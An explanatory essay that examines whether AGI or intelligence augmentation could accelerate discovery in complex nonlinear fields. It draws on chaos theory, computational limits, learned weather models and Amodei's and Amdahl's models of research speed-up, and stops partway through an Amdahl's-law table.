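# Whether AI could accelerate discovery in complex nonlinear domains such as biochemistry and economics

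## The claim and the terms it uses

Biochemists and economists study systems in which many things affect one another, such as the thousands of kinds of molecule in a cell or the millions of buyers and sellers in a market. Some writers think progress on such systems is slow because people can keep only a few variables in mind at a time, so even a very good scientist cannot follow dozens of interacting variables. They expect a more capable mind to find what people have missed. That mind might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. It might also be a human mind after intelligence augmentation, which means raising people's abilities through biological change, brain interfaces or work with software. Critics reply that scientists mostly wait for other things, such as data, experiments and permission, and that greater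 intelligence cannot shorten some of these waits, like the time a mouse takes to age.

The idea predates the machines it now relies on. In *Science and Complexity*, Weaver (1948) described a class of problems he called "organized complexity". Wirth's introduction to that essay, *Warren Weaver*, says these problems have a moderate number of variables, too interdependent for a simple formula and too organised for probability statistics to capture. Weaver expected mixed teams of scientists with huge computers to make great progress on them within fifty years. Jay Forrester, the engineer who pioneered the computer simulation of feedback in companies and cities, argued in 1971 that evolution never equipped people to interpret how societies behave, because until recently nobody needed to. Reason's *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* reprints his essay.

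### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Many valuable open problems concern systems of many interacting variables.
2. Unaided people, and the models they usually build, handle such systems badly.
3. This weakness slows progress more than missing data, slow experiments or institutions do.
4. AGI, or people with augmented intelligence, would handle such systems better.

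Therefore discovery in these fields would speed up.

Few people dispute the first premise. *AI for Science* (2023) finds interest in the dynamics of complex systems across the natural, medical and social sciences.

MacLeod and Nersessian's *Modeling complexity* (2018) bears on the second premise. They spent five years observing two groups that build computer models of the chemistry of cells. One modeller was trying to repair a set of equations for how a bacterium breaks down sugar, because the equations missed a known peak in one chemical at several glucose levels. She worked through the concentrations step by step on paper until she had what the modellers call a feel for the model. She could then reason about a few variables at a time. For example, she could see that one quantity depended on two others that were both rising, so it could never fall, and something must be missing from the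 network. MacLeod and Nersessian conclude that working memory probably limits the size of network that anyone can build reliably in this way. They infer this from interviews and from older experiments on how people reason about pulleys, and did not measure anyone's memory against the size of their models.

That premise depends heavily on the word "unaided". The modeller had a computer, which did arithmetic no one could do in their head and drew the curves she reasoned from. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) makes a similar point about much older tools, arguing that when mathematicians hit the limits of their own minds, they invent a new formalism that brings the problem back within reach. So the premise is probably true of unaided minds but much weaker as a description of science.

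Premise 3 is that human thinking is the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Most of the disagreement is about this premise. The modellers whom MacLeod and Nersessian watched nearly always lacked data, had to guess at many of the numbers in their equations, and could rarely get a collaborator to run an experiment when they needed it. A faster thinker would have faced the same gaps. Even Kitano (2021), who supports the argument, wavers on this premise. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, a proposal to build AI that makes Nobel-quality discoveries, he blames both human cognitive limits and sociological constraints for hampering science, and later writes that the speed and accuracy of experiments will decide whether the project succeeds.

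The premise looks strongest where no experiment is necessary. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, cites a public table of the largest known graphs (networks of points and links) for 126 combinations of two constraints. Between January and early October 2026, as AI-assisted search became common, contributors replaced 192 records across 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused the rise, and the older records are incomplete. Still, a computer can both propose and check a graph. His imagined search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, by contrast, depends on laboratory work. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, simulation cuts them to forty, the laboratory picks six to make, and instrument time allows for only two.

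The claims about premise 4 are bold. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) says AI can tackle domains with far too many dimensions for people, and that it has begun to do so in biology. King, who led the development of two early robot scientists, expects AI to investigate systems too complicated for unaided human science in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) considers extending human ability instead. It distinguishes what natural law forbids from what the present human brain cannot work out, and suggests that evolution or design could lift the brain's limit, but leaves open whether anyone can do so.

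Even if people are poor at reasoning about complex nonlinear systems and AI is better, AI may not accelerate discovery. Being better at a task speeds up discovery only if that task was holding discovery up.

### Nonlinearity, interaction, feedback and chaos

A system is nonlinear when its response is not proportional to its causes. In an invented example, one tablet of drug A lowers a patient's blood pressure by 10 points and two tablets lower it by 12, so doubling the dose does not double the effect. Drug B alone lowers the pressure by 8 points, but A and B together lower it by 30, which is 12 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 12 points come from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Drug A lowers the pressure by 10 points in a patient who does not take B and by 22 in a patient who does, so A has no single effect, and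 a trial of A alone cannot measure the larger one.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of genes. Twenty genes form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If each gene can be on or off, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A laboratory that tested a thousand a day would need almost three years, and human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. These counts are a worst case, because most combinations may do nothing surprising. A learned model is fitted to data and predicts a system's behaviour without solving its underlying equations. The hope is that it can identify the combinations that matter from a small sample.

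Feedback is a loop in which a system's output changes its own later input, often after a delay. Farmers create one when they decide how much to plant based on the current price. Suppose each year's price is 20 minus the size of the harvest, and each harvest equals the previous year's price. If the price starts at 10, it stays there. If it starts at 14, the next harvest is 14, which pushes the price down to 6. The harvest after that is 6, and the price returns to 14. The price keeps alternating between 14 and 6 even if the weather and people's tastes never change, so an economist who looks for an outside cause of each year's price will not find one. Cells contain many similar loops, in which the end product of a chain of reactions often slows down the first reaction.

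Chaos is behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so that detailed prediction fails after a limited time. The usual toy example is the logistic map. Let *x* be an animal population as a fraction of the most that the land could hold, and let next year's value be 4*x*(1 − *x*), so that a small population grows and a crowded one crashes. Here are two populations that start almost equal:

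| Year | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.273 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.449 | 0.513 |

By year 9, a gap of one thousandth has grown to half the possible range. While the gap is small, it roughly doubles each year on average, so counting the first population a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten years of useful forecast. This system has a single variable and a rule that fits on one line, so its difficulty doesn't come from limits on how much a mind can hold.

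Nonlinearity does not always lead to chaos, either. With a 2 in place of the 4 in the rule, both populations are within a thousandth of 0.5 by year 4 and stay there.

### Five difficulties that share a name

"Complex" can mean any of these troubles, or several at once, and biochemistry and economics do not have them in the same measure:

| Source of difficulty | Biochemistry | Economics |
|---|---|---|
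| Too many interactions | Severe: genes, proteins and drugs alter one another's effects | Severe: prices, wages, credit and policy move together |
| Chaos | Possible in some reaction networks, though cells often damp disturbances | Some models produce it; short, noisy records make it hard to establish |
| Computing cost | Severe when simulating molecules from physics | Mostly a problem for models that track many different households and firms |
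| Missing measurements | Severe, but a laboratory can often fill the gap, given time and money | Severe, and often permanent: nobody can rerun a financial crisis |
| Subjects who react to the theory about them | Absent for molecules; microbes and tumours evolve around a drug, but they do not read the paper | Widespread: traders, firms and voters act on forecasts |

Greater intelligence would most plausibly help with the interactions, where the information may already be in the data but is hard to see. Chaos and the amount of computation required set some limits on any intelligence, though clever methods can reduce the computation. For example, a simulation that follows the atoms of a protein advances by about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step, so simulating a thousandth of a second takes around a trillion steps.

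Missing measurements are a harder problem because, as DeBardeleben remarks, no model has access to a measurement that nobody has made. Intelligence is very useful for choosing the next measurement well, but someone must still make it.

The problem of subjects reacting to a theory about them arises mainly in the social sciences. If traders believe a forecast that a share will rise on Friday, they buy it today, so the price rises before then. King considers it a great advantage of natural science that nature doesn't try to fool the experimenter, even if experiments are noisy, whereas people in business and politics often do try to fool others. So an AI success in biochemistry is weak evidence about economics, even though people making the argument tend to mention the two fields together.

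### Predicting, controlling, discovering

Predicting a system means saying what it will do, controlling it means changing what it does, and discovering how it works means finding the causes and mechanisms that produce its behaviour. People can often do one of these without the others. A falling barometer helps forecasters predict a storm, but pushing the needle back up would not prevent it. Doctors used aspirin to control pain for some seventy years before anyone explained how it works. Geologists know why earthquakes happen but cannot predict when the next one will strike.

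Evidence for one of these is often used to support another. Predicting protein shapes very well, for example, does not by itself show that a system speeds up the search for a mechanism or a cure. King, who is not an AI sceptic, makes the same distinction, arguing that people usually supply a predictive model's problem, training data and measure of success, and that the model need not pose a new question or design a decisive experiment. Control requires more than accurate forecasting, because forecasts can rely on correlations that break as soon as someone intervenes.

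*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) observes that discovery used to require human understanding but may no longer, since a machine could find something true and useful that no person yet understands. Earlier philosophers of science could ignore this possibility. Whether to count such a finding as a discovery depends on what one wants it for. A patient may not care whether anyone understands it, but a biochemist who hopes to build on it probably will.

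### A published version, and the replies to it

In *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) states the claim about human limits bluntly: systems have outgrown human "cognitive bandwidth". He argues that specialists respond by narrowing their expertise, which leaves gaps between them, and that much is lost when they try to communicate across those gaps. When people don't understand something, he says, they fall back on bias. He proposes AGI that can expand its own mind to fit the problem. He also considers linking human brains into a hive mind through brain interfaces, but dismisses this as more remote and likely to divide the people who are connected from everyone else.

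The paper is mostly about government and only briefly about science, and not all of its examples support Atreides's case. One is that since 1922 the south-western states of the US have allocated more water from the Colorado River than flows down it. That is a real failure, but people are able to compare two numbers, and the trouble looks more like politics. Atreides also quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek on the impossibility of giving all the data about a society to a single mind. But Hayek's point concerns where the information is, and a bigger mind without it is no better placed. Atreides even says that groups of people can reach superintelligence by working together in ways that reduce bias, which sounds like a case for better institutions.

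He also has his own definition of "AGI", which requires consciousness, emotional experience and free will. Under this definition, an AI that matched people at every cognitive task but felt nothing would be only a tool, and he thinks such tools are making matters worse. His laboratory builds the kind of systems he recommends.

One of the main objections to the wider argument is that some systems are chaotic or take too much computation, which would limit any intelligence. DeBardeleben argues that if reasoning became easy to obtain, the pace would instead depend on choosing questions, getting access to experiments, validating results and finding an institution to take responsibility. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists similar limiting factors, although he expects large gains. King argues that the lone human mind is the wrong thing to compare AI with, because modern science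 already consists of people, instruments, databases and programs working together. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, doubts that intelligence alone explains human success. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) judges that AI has produced nothing comparable to the most transformative discoveries in history and so far works best inside research programmes that people design and direct. Better modelling may also not be enough to master a society. *Magical systems thinking*, in Works in Progress, says that Forrester's model of the world ruled out the combination of growth and environmental recovery that followed. It notes that world output is now about five times its 1970 level and that the death rate from air pollution has almost halved since 1990.

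## Limits on prediction that hold for any intelligence, and the test from weather forecasting

Chaos and the amount of computation that some predictions require would limit AGI as well as people, but people disagree about how much of science these limits put out of reach. Weather forecasting is the best test so far because the atmosphere is chaotic, physicists know its equations, and machine-learning models now compete directly with models that solve those equations.

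### How far ahead anyone can see

Call the error in the first measurement of a chaotic system δ₀. After a time *t* it has grown to about δ₀e^(λ*t*), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the system drives two nearly identical starts apart. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

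*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

How far ahead a forecast can reach depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time. Counting the animal population a thousand times more precisely therefore extended the forecast by only about ten years.

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, considered a pinball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 cm. Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles that difference. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* = 5*d* apart. So each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least five.

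If the uncertainty starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should hit the middle of a disk might miss it altogether. The horizon formula, with 2 cm as the tolerated error, gives the number of bounces for other starting precisions:

| Uncertainty in the starting position | Bounces before it reaches 2 cm |
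|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 0.0001 nanometres | 16.2 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision extends the forecast by about four bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out the last row, because fixing the ball's position more tightly than an atom's width makes its velocity less certain, which spoils the forecast after a similar number of bounces. Heninger allows that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might beat people at predicting the ball's position after eight bounces, but it would also be guessing after twelve.

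### Low ceilings and ways around them

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, generalise from cases like this one. A mind far above ours might do no better than us at a task because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because the task has a "low ceiling", meaning that it is too hard for anyone to do well. They argue that predicting a chaotic system far ahead has a low ceiling. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. It would still have to start from imprecise measurements and from theories that people have tested only under some conditions. It would also face thermal and quantum noise, which no instrument can remove.

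Heninger and Johnson also concede that a chaotic system's statistics are often predictable even when its particular behavior is not, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. For example, we can predict that January in Paris will be colder than July, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next January. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, and in others they depend on how the system started. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed even in these systems, without recovering most of the information lost to chaos.

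Much of science requires predicting only a system's statistical behavior. A biochemist who wants to know how fast an enzyme works doesn't need to know where each water molecule goes.

Critics of the low-ceiling argument reply that a capable planner would choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable things. Professional pinball players do this by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that scores well and returns it, avoiding the disks where they can. The critics also object that the argument proves too much, since chaos limits people as well and people have still landed on the Moon. Chaos would leave AI little room for improvement only if people had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and nobody has shown that they have.

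Another reply is that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push has large effects later. In the animal population from the table in the previous section, next year's value is 4*x*(1 − *x*). A population of exactly 0.75 stays at 0.75, but one that starts at 0.751 reaches 0.95 in year eight and 0.19 in year nine. If a warden counts the animals every year and adds or removes a few to bring the population back to within 0.001 of 0.75, the error only doubles between counts, so the population never strays more than about 0.002 from the target. She can do this for a century without being able to forecast at the outset what correction she will have to make in year ten.

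Steering works only while someone keeps measuring and correcting. If the warden stops, the population becomes unpredictable again within a decade. Steering helps a good deal in parts of biochemistry, where an engineer can check and adjust a fermentation tank every minute. It helps less where measurements arrive late or nobody has the authority to make corrections.

### When the calculation takes too long

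Prediction can fail even when a system is not chaotic. One computational physicist gives the example of the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, so engineers would like to calculate it for any material to within, say, 1%. In principle, they need to solve only Schrödinger's equation, which physicists have known for a century.

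Electrons repel one another, so nobody can solve the equation for each electron separately. The solution has to include a number for every joint arrangement of all the electrons. If space is divided into ten points along each of its three dimensions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and two electrons have a million joint arrangements. The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons, which gives 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, arrangements. Just storing the state would therefore take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. With *K* points per dimension and *N* electrons, the number of arrangements is *K*^(3*N*).

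Physicists therefore solve easier equations that give approximate answers. The most popular family of methods works with the overall density of electrons in place of their joint arrangements. Its simplest member, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform soup. A more accurate method called GW represents the effect of the electrons on one another more faithfully. The cost of LDA grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the cost of GW with the fourth power. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core supercomputer, and the methods differ only in how they scale, the run times are roughly these:

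| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even 19,000 years of computing would not meet the 1% target, because the methods' own errors are larger than that. The local density approximation (LDA) typically underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more. Faster versions of the GW method can be off by 20%, and in a 2006 comparison the full version was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

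Those figures are 20 years old, and even current ones would show only how good today's approximations are. Nobody knows the best accuracy achievable in a given amount of computing time, so a cleverer theorist might still improve on these approximations a lot. Learned models have already bypassed one intractable calculation by predicting the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. Proteins may be an unusually easy case, though, because evolution favoured ones that fold reliably and because biologists had already measured many of their shapes. Learned models of materials often train on the output of the approximate methods, so they inherit those methods' errors.

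The argument has another part, which I find harder to answer.

Even an exact solution would describe only an ideal crystal. The band gap of a real piece of silicon also depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, which someone has to measure. In a search for new materials like the one DeBardeleben imagines, better approximations would shorten the list of candidates, but researchers would still need to do the laboratory work.

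*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, answers a broader version of the argument, in which most interesting problems get harder so steeply as they grow that even a much better intelligence would solve only slightly larger ones and gain little. Gwern replies that the proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and that real problem-solvers rarely need exact answers or have to handle the worst case. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. It is hard in theory, yet people have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities.

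A problem-solver can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor so that robots don't need good vision. Small advantages also compound. Gwern calculates that a chess program that would win about 94% of games against the best human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

Gwern's argument is a good answer to anyone who infers from complexity theory alone that AI will be weak. It is weaker against the band-gap case, which is based on a specific quantity, a specific accuracy and the run times of actual methods. Gwern himself says that anyone arguing from complexity that AI will be limited needs a detailed analysis of that sort. For the band gap, changing the problem would often mean making the material and measuring it.

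Landgrebe and Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. In their view, building AGI would require software that emulates the human brain, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain does, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system. They also argue that predictive models are almost always out of reach in biology because so many causes act at once, though they allow exceptions for some features of single-gene and infectious diseases and for the action of antibiotics. If they are right, greater intelligence would help little in the fields where optimists expect it to help most.

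Landgrebe and Smith set a very high standard for a model, however. It must be good enough for an engineer to build a working substitute for the system, but a scientist can learn a great deal from a model that falls far short of that. One of their examples of mathematical impossibility is the *n*-body problem, which is to find a general formula for the paths of several bodies pulling on one another. No such formula exists, but space agencies calculate the paths step by step and land probes on other planets. Landgrebe and Smith also count turbulence among the problems mathematics has not solved. The atmosphere is full of turbulence, so weather forecasting shows how much their kind of impossibility matters in practice.

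### Learned models against physics

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate the conditions in each box a few minutes at a time. Learned models make forecasts without these equations, using neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather. Examples include GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network takes in the recent state of the whole atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later, usually between 6 and 24. It then uses that prediction as the next input, repeating the process for as many days as the forecaster wants.

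Learned weather models have done better than many meteorologists thought possible. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier comparisons they beat the best physics-based models on the usual measures of error for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use them in their daily work.

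AI has extended the range of weather forecasts much less than it has reduced the computing they require. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call a forecast skilful as long as its departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. By that measure, Pangu-Weather is skilful for 9.3 days and a similar model of their own for 9.1. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, say such models excel at forecasts up to 15 days ahead. They then ran nine leading models for a simulated year. Some became numerically unstable, some drifted away from a realistic climate, and some stopped reproducing the seasons. The stable ones kept producing plausible weather that depended on their starting conditions, but that doesn't show they could predict the actual weather that far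 ahead.

The learned models still depend on physics. They are trained mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by combining observations with a physics-based model, which filled the gaps between weather stations.

Even so, the networks succeeded with far less data than was once thought necessary. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a calculation that forecasting the weather from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but the networks use only 40. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today and see what happened next, and the atmosphere almost never repeats itself that closely. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how one state leads to another, so it can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence for the optimists, because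 a better method succeeded at a task that experts had a quantitative argument for considering hopeless.

### The missing butterfly effect

The horizon formula assumes that all small errors grow at the same rate, but in the atmosphere, errors that cover a smaller area grow faster. An error about one thundercloud can spoil the forecast for its surroundings within hours, whereas an error about a whole storm system takes days to spread. In an invented example, an error takes 7 days to spread from the size of a storm system to the size of a continent, 3.5 days to reach the size of a storm system from the next size down, 1.75 days for the step before that, and so on. However small the area where the error starts, the total never reaches 14 days. Better measurement then extends the forecast by less and less, and even near-perfect measurement cannot extend it past a fixed limit.

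Physics-based weather models reproduce the butterfly effect in the strict sense meteorologists use, which is the very fast growth of the smallest errors. When researchers start such a model many times from almost identical states, the smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the same test on learned models and found only steady exponential growth, at a rate that did not depend on the size of the starting error. The learned models are still chaotic, but they don't reproduce this effect.

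Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned parts. In all four, uncertainty moved from smaller to larger scales over five days, as it should. They conclude that the models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of uncertainty at small scales, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. All the forecasts began on a single date in June 2021, and at scales of about 400 km, three of the models started with the maximum possible spread, so it could not grow. NeuralGCM started well below the maximum, and its spread did not grow.

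To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a toy model of the atmosphere in which 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones stand for small disturbances. They trained networks of identical design on different portions of its output. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full output showed something very like the butterfly effect, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

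They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version is skilful for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version, which shows fast error growth, is skilful for only 2.0 days. Part of this loss may arise because the one-hour version has to process its own output 24 times as often and has more chances to go wrong, so the toy atmosphere is cleaner evidence of the trade-off.

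Their explanation is that coarse training data leave out the small, fast motions that carry errors to the large scales, while the network still learns the average effect of those motions. In the toy atmosphere, the network trained on coarse data had a λ for the slow variables about one eighth of the true value, so its errors grew far more slowly than they would in a faithful simulation. Training on coarse data doesn't change the real system's λ, so it improves the forecast without removing the limit.

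The most accurate forecasting models in these experiments were the least faithful to the physics, so a model can predict a system well without revealing how it works. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards, and theirs was skilful for 6.5 days into the past. A physics-based model run backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing erase the information it would need. A scientist who treated the network as an accurate model of the atmosphere would wrongly conclude that weather is nearly reversible.

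### Whether the two-week limit is real

Forecasters have long held that the weather becomes unpredictable beyond roughly two weeks, according to *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026). *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges this limit most directly. Vonich and Hakim took two GraphCast forecasts for each day of 2020 and adjusted the starting state of each one until the forecast followed the weather that had occurred. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

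Vonich and Hakim could adjust GraphCast's starting states only in hindsight, because the method requires data on the weather being forecast. Still, if a starting state exists that leads to a good 30-day forecast, the two-week limit might reflect poor measurements more than the nature of the atmosphere. But the adjusted starting states might instead compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, which suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

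Their follow-up makes the original result look weaker still. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted a small set of numbers inside GraphCast, again separately for each forecast and in hindsight. Across 36 starting dates, this cut the forecast error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. When they allowed a different adjustment to the model for each day of the forecast, the reduction rose to 87%. So a good fit cannot show whether the error came from the starting state or the model. The procedure has millions of adjustable numbers, so it may simply be fitting each stretch of weather after the fact.

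Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The starting states that passed this test cut GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. A change that helps two different models is more likely to be a real correction, though both models learned from ERA5 and may share its mistakes. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result points to a longer limit.

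The missing butterfly effect is another reason for doubt. If learned models in general amplify tiny errors too slowly, a long prediction horizon in GraphCast may be weak evidence about the horizon of the real atmosphere. The two-week limit has survived so far and is well supported, but the estimate could still change because it rests largely on physics-based simulations, which have their own faults.

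Forecasters can predict more than two weeks ahead if they predict less detail. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and discard the details that nobody can predict at that range. Its skill is comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. As Heninger and Johnson's concession would suggest, the broad pattern remains predictable at ranges where the daily weather is not.

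### Why weather suited the method

The learned models had almost ideal conditions in weather forecasting. The ERA5 dataset gives temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at many heights, every hour, on a global grid of about a million points. Forty years of it contain about 350,000 snapshots, each with tens of millions of numbers. The laws of physics did not change during those years, so models can still learn from a storm in 1985. Developers can also score every forecast within days, so they quickly find out whether a new design is better.

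Forecasters also have simulators good enough to produce extra data. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) trained a model to make long-range forecasts in a single step. Because 40 years of records were too few for this, the training data was more than 10,000 years of artificial weather generated by an existing AI weather model. After being adapted to real conditions, the new model had skill comparable to that of ECMWF's system for forecasts several weeks ahead. The method requires a simulator that is already trustworthy.

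Even under these conditions, the models do poorly on events unlike those in their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list failure to forecast unprecedented extremes as a known fault of learned weather models. Their own tests used networks trained on the same toy atmosphere they were forecasting, so the tests don't show how well such a network would forecast an unfamiliar chaotic system. This is a serious gap for discovery, because researchers are usually most interested in cases nobody has recorded.

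Biochemistry, like weather, follows stable physical laws, but it has no comparable record of observations. Nobody has measured every kind of molecule in a living cell each hour for 40 years, and many of the best measurements destroy the cell. Testing a hypothesis can take months, whereas a weather forecast can be checked within days. Economics is even less like weather forecasting, because 40 years of quarterly figures for a country's output give 160 observations, and the rules of the economy kept changing during that time.

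## Models of how much cheaper thinking would speed up research

If each experiment takes months, a biochemist who thinks faster still spends those months waiting. How much AI could speed up her field depends on how much of the work is thinking, and on whether AI can also shorten the rest. Several people have modeled this using mostly the same arithmetic but very different numbers, few of which come from measurements of research.

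### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots (the benefit of adding one more) is low. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a task, and how soon? He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects five things to hold it back:

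- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no AI could predict them much better than people and computers already do.
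- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Despite these limits, Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that more talent could produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and many came from small projects that nobody thought promising. Most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many of them at once.

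This evidence is suggestive at best. Researchers who make several major discoveries may also have better laboratories. Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which biologists had known about for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. But they had only noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, and no experiment showed that these protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have guessed this, but would have had few virus genomes to check the guess against.

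Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments and equipment need a certain number of attempts and each attempt takes time. But he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. These views are consistent if the limit is a fixed delay, such as five successive rounds of experiments that take a year each. More thinking can't shorten those five years, but any number of projects could run at the same time if there were enough laboratories. Checking his estimate would require finding out how many successive rounds of experiments a major discovery needs and how long each round takes.

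He also expects intelligence to find ways around some of the limits over time. AI might develop cell tests that replace slow animal experiments, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or make clinical trials more efficient.

In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for the whole decade. Amodei had already addressed this in a footnote, where he says AI probably will create better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish.

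### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing, published by Gene Amdahl in 1967, shows why those returns might diminish. Suppose a research programme takes one unit of time, and a share *p* of that time is thinking. The remaining 1 − *p* goes on everything else, such as growing cells and waiting for approval. If AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, the thinking takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up:

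*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so *S* can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). For a programme that now takes ten years, the formula gives these times, with the speed-up in brackets:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years (1.8) | 5.05 years (1.98) | 5 years (2) |
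| 90% | 1.9 years (5.3) | 1.1 years (9.2) | 1 year (10) |
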